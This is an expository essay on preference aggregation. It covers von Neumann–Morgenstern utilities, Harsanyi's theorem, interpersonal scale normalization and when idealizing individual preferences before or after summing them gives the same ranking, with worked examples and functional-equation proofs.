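# Adding Up Idealized Preferences: Weighted Sums of Utilities, Interpersonal Normalization and Whether Reflection Preserves Utility Scales

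## What is being added, what is being idealized, and why could the order matter?

Preference aggregation combines the preferences of several people into one ranking that a group, or a machine acting for a group, can follow. One simple method represents each person's preferences as a numerical utility function and adds up the numbers. Idealization replaces the preferences people have now with those they would have after better information, reasoning or reflection, because people often ask for things they would not want if they knew more. Some proposals for what a very capable artificial intelligence should serve use both operations, so a designer has to choose whether to idealize each person's preferences and then add, or add first and idealize the total. The two orders give the same result only under narrow conditions, and the first difficulty is what the utility numbers mean.

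### Utilities from lotteries

The numbers come from choices under risk. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure thing is a lottery that gives one outcome probability 1. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions, then each outcome can be assigned a number so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. Such an assignment is called a von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility function. A lottery's expected number is the sum of its outcomes' numbers, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

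Completeness requires that the person can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity requires that these comparisons never run in a circle. Continuity requires that when the person ranks one outcome between two others, some lottery over the outer two is exactly as good to that person as the middle one. Independence requires that mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a comparison, with the same probability, does not reverse the preference.

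In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. This ordering doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. We can find out by offering her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raising the chance of Cardiff until she likes the lottery exactly as much as a certain trip to Bangkok. Suppose this happens at a chance of 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4, because the lottery's expected utility is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1.

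Her preferences don't determine the choice of 0 and 1, though. We could instead assign 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, and Bangkok would then get 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. If *u* is the first set of numbers and *u′* the second, then *u′* = 4*u* + 1. In general, any two vNM utility functions for the same preferences satisfy *u′* = *au* + *b*, where *a* is a positive number and *b* is any constant. This is a positive affine transformation, like the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which moves the zero and changes the size of a degree.

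So a person's preferences fix only the ratios between differences in utility. The *utility function* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site with encyclopedia-style entries, gives the example of an agent who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla by 60% as much as they prefer vanilla to no ice cream. Multiplying all of the agent's utilities by 2 or by 1/2, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change that 60% or anything the agent would do.

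This freedom is harmless for one person but starts to matter with two. Imagine a second traveller who has exactly the same preferences as the first, down to the 3/4. Both would make the same choices between lotteries, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, Cardiff may be a dream come true for one and merely the best of a bad lot for the other. Without a further assumption, we therefore cannot tell from their vNM utility functions whether Cardiff is worth more to the first traveller than to the second.

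### Adding, and what a weight is

Take a profile, that is, a list with one utility function for each person. The weighted sum multiplies each function by a positive number, the person's weight, and adds the results:

*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

The best outcome for the group is the one with the highest weighted sum of individual utilities, and the group ranks lotteries by the expected value of that sum. The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for using a weighted sum in 1955.

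A person's weight shows how much they count only once someone has chosen a scale for their utility, meaning the unit in which their utility differences are compared with other people's. Multiplying a utility function by 3 and giving it a weight of 1 adds as much to the total as leaving the function unchanged and giving it a weight of 3. Two people who each have a weight of 1 can therefore differ threefold in influence, in either direction, depending on the scales chosen for their utilities.

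Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) use a fruit-sharing example in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* to show what a weight means once the scale is fixed. Two people both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each person's scale runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. The moral scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. The first person's weight is then the moral value of giving that person a banana while the other gets a coconut. If a different pair of fruits marked the ends of the first person's scale, the weight would have to change too, even though nobody's tastes or moral judgements had changed. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add that, because the unit is arbitrary, the weights can also be built into the scales, which leaves an unweighted sum.

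For this reason, "equal weights" is an incomplete instruction. The discussion post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that an AI acting for everyone should maximize a weighted sum of utilities. It specifies that each person's utility function must be one particular function, distinct from its double, for the addition to make sense. Doubling a function changes the sum even though the preferences it describes stay the same.

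### Idealizing, before or after

People idealize each other's preferences in everyday life. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, part of an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice from the refrigerator. There is none, so you bring lemonade, because that is what your friend would ask for if they saw the shelves. More ambitious idealizations imagine what a person would want if they had also heard more arguments or understood their own motives better.

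Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is one proposal that needs this step. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, so far as those wants agree. He looked for strong agreement among the extrapolated wishes of many individuals, counting both the strength of a wish and the number of people who hold it, but he gave no formula for a weighted sum. Such a sum is one way to make the combination exact, and the post on Harsanyi's theorem recommends it.

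Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the design of any AI that follows the combined views of society into decisions about standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). He argues that designers must make all these decisions at the start and cannot leave them to the AI. Idealizing a person's wishes fits most naturally under measurement, which would put it before aggregation. But it could also come after aggregation, so there are two orders to compare.

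In the individual-first order, we idealize each person's utilities and then add them. In the group-first order, we add people's present utilities and then idealize the resulting social utility function, as though it belonged to a single agent who could learn and reflect. Similarly, a committee can brief every member before they settle on a plan, or it can let them settle on a plan and then ask someone better informed to improve it.

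"Individual-first" refers only to where in the process the utilities are added, and doesn't imply that people reflect in isolation. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to include people growing up together and influencing one another, and warned against working out who someone would become alone in a padded cell. A person's idealized utilities may therefore depend on conversations with everybody else.

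Another practical reason to idealize first is that real people often break the vNM conditions, in which case they have no vNM utility function to add. In the best-known example, due to the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The two decisions differ only in a 66% chance that pays $2,400 under both options in the first decision and nothing under both options in the second. By independence, this shared outcome should not affect the choice, so no vNM utility function fits both preferences. When a reader of the post on Harsanyi's theorem objected that humans are not rational in the vNM sense, another replied that an extrapolation phase would presumably come first and produce rational preferences.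 That is a fair answer if reflection does make people's preferences satisfy the vNM conditions. To compare the two orders cleanly, though, it helps to assume that everyone has a vNM utility function both before and after reflection.

The two orders *agree*, meaning that idealizing and adding commute, when they rank all lotteries the same way. Because a vNM utility function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, this happens exactly when the social function from one order is a positive affine transformation of the social function from the other. The totals themselves may differ. Agreement on the best, second and worst outcomes is not enough, since two functions can rank those outcomes the same way but rank gambles over them differently.

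### Ann and Bob

Suppose Ann and Bob must share one of three outcomes, A, B or C, and their utilities get equal weight. Ann likes A best and Bob likes C best. B is a compromise that suits Ann slightly better than it suits Bob. Suppose also that reflection triples all of Ann's utilities and leaves Bob's unchanged.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann now | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Bob now | 0 | 5 | 10 |
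| **Sum now** | **10** | **11** | **10** |
| Ann after reflection | 30 | 18 | 0 |
| Bob after reflection | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| **Sum after reflection** | **30** | **23** | **10** |

B wins on present utilities, with 11 against 10 each for A and C. A wins in the individual-first order, with 30 against 23 for B and 10 for C.

The group-first order starts from the present sums of 10, 11 and 10 and idealizes them. It is not obvious what reflection would do to a total that belongs to neither Ann nor Bob, but in the mildest case it leaves the ranking of the outcomes unchanged. B then still wins, whether the numbers triple to 30, 33 and 30 or stay the same. Ann and Bob therefore get B under this procedure and A under the other, even though the starting preferences and the equal weights are the same.

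A factor much smaller than three would also change the result. If reflection multiplies Ann's numbers by *k*, the totals are 10*k* for A, 6*k* + 5 for B and 10 for C, so B has the highest total only while *k* is between 5/6 and 5/4. An increase of 30% is enough to put A ahead of B, by 13 to 12.8. If Bob's numbers grew by the same factor as Ann's, every total would grow in proportion and B would keep its lead, so rescaling can change the ranking only if it changes one person's scale relative to the other's.

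The same example shows why agreement has to cover lotteries. Multiplying Ann's numbers by ten instead of three gives totals of 100, 65 and 10, which rank the outcomes in the same order as 30, 23 and 10. But the two sums give different answers if the group has to choose between B for certain and a lottery with a 63% chance of A and a 37% chance of C. The lottery is worth 22.6 against B's 23 with the factor of three, and 66.7 against B's 65 with the factor of ten. An AI acting under uncertainty could therefore choose differently under the two sums, even though both rank A first.

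Tripling Ann's utilities is a positive affine transformation, so she would choose the same way between any two lotteries over A, B and C before and after reflection. For example, before reflection she was indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, because 6 is 60% of 10. She is still indifferent afterwards, because 18 is 60% of 30. Yet the group's choice has moved from B to A, and Bob, whose preferences have not changed either, now gets his worst outcome instead of his middle one.

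The tripling of Ann's utilities may be only a change of scale, in which case cutting her weight to 1/3 cancels it and restores both the old sum and the choice of B. But Ann may instead have come to care three times as much about all of these outcomes, relative to Bob, and then the correction discards what she learned about herself. We can't tell from her choices between lotteries which has happened.

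## Why add utilities as a weighted sum, and what does that argument leave open?

Instead of adding its members' utilities, a group could multiply them, rank outcomes by how the worst-off member fares, or ignore the numbers and hold a vote. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem gives a reason to add. If the group ranks lotteries as coherently as each member does, and is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, then a weighted sum of the members' utilities represents the group's ranking.

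### The theorem

There are three premises:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the vNM conditions, so each person has a vNM utility function *u*ᵢ.
- The social ranking of lotteries satisfies the same conditions, so it has a vNM utility function *W* of its own.
- Whenever every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the social ranking places them level. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

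It follows that there are numbers *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ and *b* such that

*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*

The constant *b* does not affect the ranking. The *w*'s are coefficients that cannot yet be called weights, because some may be negative. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities in each lottery, because similar premises can contradict one another when people's beliefs differ, as Mongin and Pivato explain in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*.

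The theorem assumes that someone, perhaps a planner or the designer of an AI, already ranks lotteries on the group's behalf, and it describes the form this social ranking must take.

Harsanyi thought his premises almost trivial. Pareto indifference is easier to defend than the vNM conditions on the social ranking. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk connect Pareto indifference with Harsanyi's ethical individualism, on which moral evaluation depends only on how individuals fare, and a state or a culture has no separate interests to add. The vNM conditions are more open to dispute, as the example of Ann and Bob shows. Ann's utilities for outcomes A and C are 10 and 0, and Bob's are 0 and 10. With equal weights, A and C are each worth 10 to the group, so a coin toss between them must also be worth 10. The economist Peter Diamond objected to this kind of result in 1967, because a toss gives Ann and Bob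 an equal chance, which seems fairer than just giving one of them their favourite outcome. Anyone who ranks the toss above both A and C has given up the vNM conditions, so Harsanyi's theorem no longer applies to them.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate why these premises lead to addition with an example about fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. On one coin toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. On another, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. On both tosses, Ann has a 50% chance of an apple and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry, so neither prefers one toss to the other, and the social ranking must rank the two tosses equally. If coconuts for both count as 0, the value of pleasing both people must equal the value of pleasing Ann alone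 plus the value of pleasing Bob alone.

### A proof for finitely many outcomes

When there are only finitely many outcomes, the proof takes a few lines of linear algebra. With *m* outcomes, a utility function and a lottery are each a list of *m* numbers. For two lotteries *p* and *q*, let *d* = *p* − *q*. Each entry of *d* is the change in one outcome's probability when we replace *q* with *p*, and the entries add up to 0. If person *i* has utility function *u*ᵢ, the replacement changes their expected utility by *u*ᵢ · *d*, which we calculate by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

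Pareto indifference now means that if *u*ᵢ · *d* = 0 for every person, then *W* · *d* = 0. A shift of probability that leaves everyone's expected utility unchanged must also leave expected social utility unchanged. This holds for every list *d* whose entries add up to 0, however large they are, because the positive and negative entries have the same total, ignoring signs, and dividing *d* by that total gives the difference between two lotteries.

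Next, split *W* into *v* + *r*, where *v* is the combination of *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ and the constant list (1, 1, …, 1) that is closest to *W*. The remainder *r* is perpendicular to *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ and the constant list, meaning that its product with each of them is 0.

Because *r* is perpendicular to the constant list, its entries add up to 0, so we can treat *r* itself as a shift of probability. Because *r* is also perpendicular to every *u*ᵢ, this shift leaves everyone's expected utility unchanged. Pareto indifference then gives *W* · *r* = 0. But

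*W* · *r* = *v* · *r* + *r* · *r* = *r* · *r*

and *r* · *r* is a sum of squares, which is 0 only if every entry of *r* is 0. So *W* = *v*, and social utility is a combination of the individual utilities plus a constant.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, sketch a proof that goes outcome by outcome, which makes it easier to see where the proof uses the premise. To apply their idea to Ann and Bob, add a fourth outcome D that is worth 4 to Ann and 5 to Bob. A coin toss between A and C gives each of them an expected utility of 5, and so does a coin toss between B and D. The social ranking must therefore rank the two tosses equally. This means that *W*(A) + *W*(C) = *W*(B) + *W*(D), so the social utilities of A, B and C determine that of D. If A, B and C have social utilities of 10, 11 and 10, D must have 9, which is the sum of Ann's 4 and Bob's 5.

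Without D, any vNM ranking of lotteries over A, B and C satisfies Pareto indifference in this example, because no shift of probability among the three outcomes leaves both Ann and Bob unaffected. A perverse planner could assign 10 to A, 0 to B and 10 to C. This, too, is a combination of Ann's and Bob's utilities, with a coefficient of −10 for each and a constant of 110.

Harsanyi's own proof had a gap. Coulhon and Mongin (1989) call it faulty in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point to an unstated assumption that any outcome for one person can occur together with any outcome for another. The proof above doesn't need that assumption, and economists had published several other sound proofs by the end of the 1980s.

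### When the weights are positive, and when they are unique

A stronger Pareto condition excludes the perverse planner. Pivato's *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* summarizes the results from a 1991 survey by the economist John Weymark. If the social ranking agrees whenever everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, we can choose coefficients that are all zero or positive. Strong Pareto also requires the social ranking to place the first lottery strictly higher when everyone finds it at least as good and at least one person strictly prefers it. Under strong Pareto, we can choose coefficients that are all positive, so it makes sense to call them weights.

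Bob is indifferent between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, since both are worth 5 to him, while Ann prefers B by 6 to 5. The social utility of B therefore exceeds that of the coin toss by Ann's coefficient, which strong Pareto makes positive. Bob's coefficient can be isolated by comparing B with a lottery that gives a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, since both are worth 6 to Ann and Bob prefers B by 5 to 4.

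Comparisons like these also determine the weights. If each person has a preference between some two lotteries that leave everyone else indifferent, the weights are unique apart from a common factor, which only changes the scale of *W*. This condition holds exactly when nobody's utility function is a weighted sum of other people's plus a constant.

This condition fails when two people have identical utility functions. Weights of 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 3 and −1 then all give the same total, which is why strong Pareto guarantees only that we *can* choose positive weights. The condition also fails whenever there are at least as many people as outcomes, because with *m* outcomes, at most *m* − 1 utility functions can be independent. So when a whole population chooses from a short list of policies, the social ranking never determines everyone's weight.

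Even where the weights are unique, they depend on a social ranking that someone has already chosen. A planner who is indifferent between A and C gives Ann and Bob equal weights on these scales. Another planner might give Ann a weight of 2 and Bob 1, so that A, B and C are worth 20, 17 and 10. Both planners' rankings satisfy every premise of the theorem. Mongin and Pivato note that Harsanyi accepted this in 1955, when he let each observer choose their own weights for the individuals, and they regret that he later moved away from this view.

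### Do vNM utilities measure welfare?

The economist Amartya Sen accepted the theorem as mathematics, but he called it "primarily a representation theorem" and denied that it supported utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. Utilitarians need numbers that measure how well off people are, but Sen argued that the theorem's only notion of individual utility is the vNM numbers, which describe how people choose between lotteries.

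Ranking outcomes by the sum of utilities can differ from ranking them by total welfare if people's utilities are not proportional to their welfare. In an example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. One outcome gives two people 5 units of welfare each, and another gives one of them 10 and the other none, so total welfare is 10 in both. The sum of utilities is about 4.5 in the first outcome and 3.2 in the second. A planner who adds utilities therefore favours the equal outcome, while a planner who maximizes total welfare would be indifferent.

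Mongin and Pivato raise the same problem for strength of preference. Suppose someone prefers $500 for certain to a 50% chance of $1,000. Their vNM utility then rises more from $0 to $500 than from $500 to $1,000. This doesn't show that the first $500 matters more to them than the second, because the inequality only restates their choice, and a dislike of gambling would lead to the same choice.

Weymark made the related point that we don't have to use vNM functions. If someone's utilities are all positive, squaring each lottery's expected utility as a whole keeps all lotteries in the same order. If we described people by these squares, social utility would be a sum of square roots. So the linear form of Harsanyi's conclusion depends partly on how we choose to describe people's preferences.

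Whether vNM utilities actually match strength of preference is a separate question. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, judged the experimental evidence to be mostly against such a match. Mongin and Pivato later remarked that some critics show only that vNM utility need not measure strength of preference, but conclude that it does not.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply to Sen by supplying what he found missing. They imagine an observer who already has a welfare measure for each person, in units comparable across people, and who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare. Each person's welfare measure must order these outcomes as the person does, but it need not be a vNM function. The crucial assumption is that the observer can extend this ranking to lotteries while satisfying the vNM conditions and Pareto indifference.

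Harsanyi's theorem then applies to the extended ranking, so total welfare must order the riskless outcomes exactly as some weighted sum of vNM utilities does. For two people with welfare levels *x* and *y*, this means that

*f*(*x* + *y*) = *g*(*x*) + *h*(*y*)

where *g* and *h* convert each person's welfare into weighted vNM utility and *f* converts total welfare into social utility. Now move one unit of welfare from the second person to the first. The left side does not change, so *g* must rise by exactly as much as *h* falls. The size of that fall depends only on where the second person started, so *g* must rise by the same amount wherever the first person started. The same goes for *h*, and for transfers of any size. Provided that the functions are continuous and that people's welfare levels can vary independently, *g* and *h* have to be straight lines, which makes each person's welfare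 measure a vNM utility function after all. It follows that anyone who satisfies Harsanyi's premises, whether or not they started out as a utilitarian, ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of expected welfare.

Suppose people's vNM utilities are the square roots of their welfare. Total welfare ranks the distributions (5, 5), (10, 0) and (0, 10) equally, but no weighted sum of the square roots with positive weights does. Someone who accepts this assumption and also thinks that social welfare is the sum of individual welfare therefore has to give up either Pareto indifference or a vNM social ranking.

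This is a good answer to Sen's claim that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism, and Fleurbaey and Mongin claim no more for it. It leaves Diamond's objection unanswered and allows unequal weights. The more important limit for adding up idealized utilities is that the imagined observer starts with welfare numbers in a common unit, so the argument assumes that welfare can be compared between people without showing how to compare it.

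### When the Pareto condition nearly holds

Real planners, and AI systems that estimate what people want, are unlikely to respect unanimity perfectly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento 2026) proves that the theorem still holds approximately when the lapses are small, which makes it more useful in practice. If the social utilities of two lotteries differ by at most ε whenever everyone is indifferent between them, then some weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant lies within ε/2 of social utility at every lottery. The converse also holds, and a similar approximate version of the "at least as good for everyone" condition gives weights that are zero or positive.

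One of Nascimento's examples, with a number filled in, shows where the half comes from. One person cares only about getting outcome X, another cares only about avoiding it, and both are indifferent between Y and Z. The planner assigns X, Y and Z social utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1. Since neither person distinguishes Y from Z, every weighted sum must give both the same value. The closest shared value is 0.95, which misses each by 0.05, half of the planner's 0.1 departure from Pareto indifference. If the planner had assigned 0 to Y instead, the departure would be 1 and the smallest possible error would be 0.5. Assigning 0.5 to every outcome would do just as well, so the result is trivial in that case.

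Nascimento measures ε on the planner's scale. Rescaling the individuals' utilities doesn't change the bound, because the coefficients can adjust to compensate. The result therefore supports the additive form of the social ranking but doesn't determine the weights, so two planners with ε = 0 can still disagree about how much weight to give Ann's utility.

### One profile at a time

Harsanyi's theorem concerns a single profile of one utility function for each person and one social ranking. A designer who applies it first to people's present preferences and then to their idealized preferences gets two sets of weights, and nothing in the theorem connects them. Coulhon and Mongin note more generally that the theorem does not imply that the weights should stay the same when the utility functions change. Sen had made this one of his complaints, and Mongin agrees that a proper argument for utilitarianism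 needs weights that do not depend on the particular utilities being added.

This gap accounts for the whole disagreement between the two orders in Ann and Bob's case. Once reflection has tripled Ann's utilities, the individual-first order gives totals of 30, 23 and 10 and selects A, while the mildest group-first order keeps the totals at 10, 11 and 10 and selects B. The group-first totals are also weighted sums of the *idealized* utilities, with a weight of 1/3 for Ann and 1 for Bob. Both sets of totals use positive weights, so both satisfy strong Pareto for the idealized preferences, and both choices are consistent with Harsanyi's premises.

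People who agree now and disagree later create a further difficulty. Suppose that Ann and Carol both assign 10 to outcome X and 0 to outcome Y, and that a planner's present ranking implies only that their two weights add up to 2. How the 2 is split makes no difference today. Reflection then leaves Ann's utilities unchanged but changes Carol's to 0 for X and 12 for Y. With weights of 1 and 1, Y has the higher total, 12 to 10. With 1.5 for Ann and 0.5 for Carol, X has the higher total, 15 to 6. The planner's ranking of present lotteries could therefore be complete and coherent and still not determine whether to choose X or Y after reflection.

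### Unanimous now, or unanimous after reflection?

The Pareto condition also applies to one profile of preferences at a time, so it can hold for people's idealized preferences and fail for their present ones. Suppose Ann and Bob are planning a trip together and both want to go to the coast, though on reflection both would rather go to the mountains. Ranking the mountains above the coast then satisfies the condition for their idealized preferences but violates it for their present ones.

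| | Coast | Mountains |
|---|---|---|
| Ann now | 4 | 2 |
| Bob now | 3 | 1 |
| Ann after reflection | 1 | 5 |
| Bob after reflection | 2 | 3 |
| **Sum after reflection** | **3** | **8** |

If we add the idealized utilities, the group goes to the mountains. This follows the preference they would all have after idealization but overrides the one they all have now. Any positive weights would give the same result.

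Someone who believes in idealization will not see this as a defect, since correcting shared mistakes is one of the reasons to idealize. One reading of the theorem also supports them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk follow the philosopher John Broome in stating the Pareto condition in terms of what is better for each person, not what each person prefers. If reflection brings people's preferences closer to their own good, that version of the condition should be applied to the idealized profile. It is still awkward that Ann and Bob, as they are now, would both object to the trip the procedure chose for them.

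No social ranking can satisfy strong Pareto in both profiles for the trip, since the two unanimous preferences point in opposite directions. Even the weaker condition of Pareto indifference can usually be met in both profiles only by a ranking that is indifferent between everything. By Harsanyi's theorem, *W* would have to be a combination of the present utilities plus a constant and also a combination of the idealized utilities plus a constant. With two people and five outcomes, the possible utility functions form a four-dimensional space if we ignore constants, which don't affect rankings. The combinations of the two present utilities form a plane in this space, and so do the combinations of the two idealized ones. Two such planes ordinarily meet only at the point that represents indifference between everything. Special idealizations avoid this result. For example, tripling Ann's utilities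 leaves the plane unchanged.

### Rules that cover every profile

To connect the weights in different profiles, we need a theorem about a multi-profile rule rather than a single ranking. Such a rule assigns a social ranking to every possible profile of vNM utility functions, so we can impose conditions on how the rankings in different profiles relate.

Coulhon and Mongin published the first such version of Harsanyi's theorem, using a condition they call extended neutrality. If lottery *p* in one profile gives each person the same utility as lottery *q* gives that person in another profile, extended neutrality requires *p* in the first profile to have the same social utility as *q* in the second. Social utility is then the same function *F* of the individual utilities in every profile.

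For any two lists of numbers, there is a profile in which lottery *p* gives people the first list as their utilities and lottery *q* gives them the second. A coin toss between *p* and *q* gives them the average of the two lists. Since social utility is a vNM function, the social utility of the toss must be the average of the social utilities of *p* and *q*. So *F* of an average is the average of the *F*'s, and the same holds for uneven mixtures. The only functions with this property are weighted sums plus a constant. Because the same *F* applies in every profile, the coefficients are the same in every profile.

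Mongin reached a similar conclusion five years later from a less demanding condition that concerns only rankings. His version of independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the rule to rank *p* against *q* the same way in two profiles whenever each person's utility for *p*, and for *q*, is the same in both. If there are at least three outcomes, this condition, Pareto indifference and a vNM social ranking in every profile together imply that one set of coefficients, unique up to a common factor, serves for all profiles. Strong Pareto makes the coefficients positive. If exchanging people's utility functions never changes the social ranking, the coefficients are also equal. This last condition, anonymity, compares different profiles, so it cannot be stated in Harsanyi's original setting.

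A multi-profile rule that gives Ann and Bob equal weights now must therefore give them equal weights after reflection, and it chooses A by 30 to 23. This supplies the missing connection between the weights before and after reflection, but only if the utility numbers mean the same thing in both profiles. Tripling Ann's utilities doesn't change her own choices, so a rule that chooses B before reflection and A afterwards is responding to the size of her numbers. We still need to explain what that size measures.

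Mongin proves that if a rule satisfies independence and strong Pareto, and multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number never changes the social ranking, then the rule is a dictatorship: whenever one particular person strictly prefers one lottery to another, the social ranking places the preferred lottery higher. The result applies to any rule that satisfies independence and strong Pareto and uses only people's preferences over lotteries, because such rescaling doesn't change those preferences. In the example of Ann and Bob, a sum with equal weights ranks B above A at first, but A above B after Ann's utilities are tripled. With other positive weights, a different multiplier would produce the same reversal. A rule that ignores multipliers can't reverse its ranking this way, so it can give weight to only Ann or only Bob.

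There are two main responses. The first is to keep independence and find a scale that holds across people and across reflection, perhaps using Harsanyi's idea of an observer who compares being Ann in one outcome with being Bob in another. The second is to weaken independence, as Peitler and Schlag do in an argument for range normalization, and let each person's scale depend on which other outcomes are possible.

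Either way, these theorems constrain only the step from individual utilities to a social ranking. That is enough for the individual-first order, because we can apply the rule directly to the idealized profile. In the group-first order, we apply reflection to a total, and no condition on the rule restricts how reflection changes totals. An idealization could triple Ann's utilities and leave the total at 10, 11 and 10 without violating any premise of Coulhon and Mongin or of Mongin. To exclude that, we need a condition on the idealization.

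## Exactly when does idealizing the sum equal summing the idealized utilities?

The missing condition has to relate reflection's effect on a total to its effect on the utilities in that total. Economists face the same problem when they try to work out an industry's output from its total number of workers, without knowing which factories they work in. Aczél (1998), in *What to do until (and when) the functional equationist arrives*, calls this the problem of consistent aggregation. If a factory's output is the square root of its workforce, 16 workers in one factory make 4 units, while 8 workers in each of two factories make about 5.7, so the total number of workers doesn't determine the output. It would if an extra worker added the same amount everywhere, and something very similar turns out to be true of utilities and reflection.

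### Changing each number by a formula

The simplest idealization is a pointwise map, which applies the same formula to all of a person's utilities, whatever the outcome. Tripling all of Ann's utilities is one example. Let *f*ᵢ be person *i*'s formula, so that an outcome worth *r*ᵢ to them now is worth *f*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ) after reflection.

In the group-first order, reflection acts only on an outcome's present total, *w*₁*r*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ. Whatever formula we apply to that total, two outcomes that tie before reflection still tie afterwards. If the individual-first order is to rank sure outcomes the same way, its totals must tie in those cases too. In other words, there must be some function *F* such that

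*w*₁*f*₁(*r*₁) + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ(*r*ₙ) = *F*(*w*₁*r*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ)

Four assumptions turn this equation into a strong restriction:

- There are at least two people, and their weights are positive and stay the same after reflection.
- Each formula *f*ᵢ depends only on person *i*'s own number and is the same in every profile.
- Each person's number can take any value in some interval, whatever the other people's numbers are.
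- Each *f*ᵢ is continuous, so it has no jumps.

Then *f*ᵢ(*r*) = *cr* + *b*ᵢ for every person, where the constant *b*ᵢ can differ from person to person but the slope *c* is the same for everyone.

Mathematicians call this Pexider's functional equation, after Jan Vilém Pexider (1874–1914), and Netuka (2009), in *Pexider’s functional equation*, solves it in a few lines. With two people, let *x* and *y* be their weighted present numbers, *w*₁*r*₁ and *w*₂*r*₂, and let *g*(*x*) and *h*(*y*) be their weighted idealized numbers. The equation becomes

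*F*(*x* + *y*) = *g*(*x*) + *h*(*y*)

The zero of each person's scale is arbitrary, so we can put it inside the interval over which their numbers vary. Setting *y* = 0 gives *F*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) + *h*(0), and setting *x* = 0 gives *F*(*y*) = *g*(0) + *h*(*y*). So *g* and *h* are both copies of *F*, shifted by a constant. Substituting them back into the equation, we get

*F*(*x* + *y*) = *F*(*x*) + *F*(*y*) − *g*(0) − *h*(0)

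Let *A*(*z*) = *F*(*z*) − *g*(0) − *h*(0). By the last equation, *A*(*x* + *y*) = *A*(*x*) + *A*(*y*). Multiplying *z* by any rational number therefore multiplies *A*(*z*) by the same number. Because *A* is continuous, this also holds for every real number, so *A*(*z*) = *cz* for some number *c*. Since *g* is *A* plus a constant, the first person's formula is *f*₁(*r*) = *g*(*w*₁*r*)/*w*₁ = *cr* + *b*₁. The weight cancels from the slope, and the same happens for the second person, so both slopes equal *c* even if the weights differ.

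With more than two people, we can compare two at a time while holding everyone else's numbers fixed. *The general linear equation on open connected sets* (Leonetti and Schwaiger, 2019) proves the result for any number of unknown functions, including when the variables stay within limited ranges. For a textbook treatment, *Pexider's Equation* (Polyanin, 2004) refers readers to *Functional Equations in Several Variables* (Aczél and Dhombres, 1989).

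### What the assumptions exclude

We could drop continuity and assume only that reflection never reverses the order of two numbers. Georg Hamel showed in 1905 that the equation for *A* has discontinuous solutions, but Netuka explains that the graph of any such solution comes arbitrarily close to every point in the plane. A bound from above or below on a single interval therefore excludes them, and an *A* that preserves order has such a bound on any interval between two points.

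The assumption about intervals matters more, as an example adapted from Aczél shows. Suppose that Ann's utility for an outcome can only be 0 or 2, and Bob's can only be 0, 2 or 3. Reflection only lowers Bob's 3 to 2.5. With equal weights, present totals of 0, 2, 3, 4 and 5 always become 0, 2, 2.5, 4 and 4.5. The two orders can therefore agree on sure outcomes, even though no straight line takes Bob's 0, 2 and 3 to 0, 2 and 2.5. A coarse scale, such as a questionnaire with three possible answers, could hide a disagreement that would appear if utilities could vary continuously.

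People's utilities also have to vary independently. If Ann and Bob had the same utilities in every profile, Ann's utilities alone would determine the total, and any pair of formulas would satisfy the equation.

The derivation has used only sure outcomes. When *c* is positive, any increasing formula for the group's total, such as cubing it, keeps these outcomes in the right order. But for the two orders to agree on lotteries over three or more outcomes in every profile, the group's formula must also be a straight line with a positive slope.

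### Agreement because nothing has changed

If *c* is positive, *cr* + *b*ᵢ is a positive affine transformation, so this idealization changes nobody's preferences. (If *c* is 0, reflection leaves everyone indifferent between everything, and if *c* is negative, it reverses everyone's preferences.)

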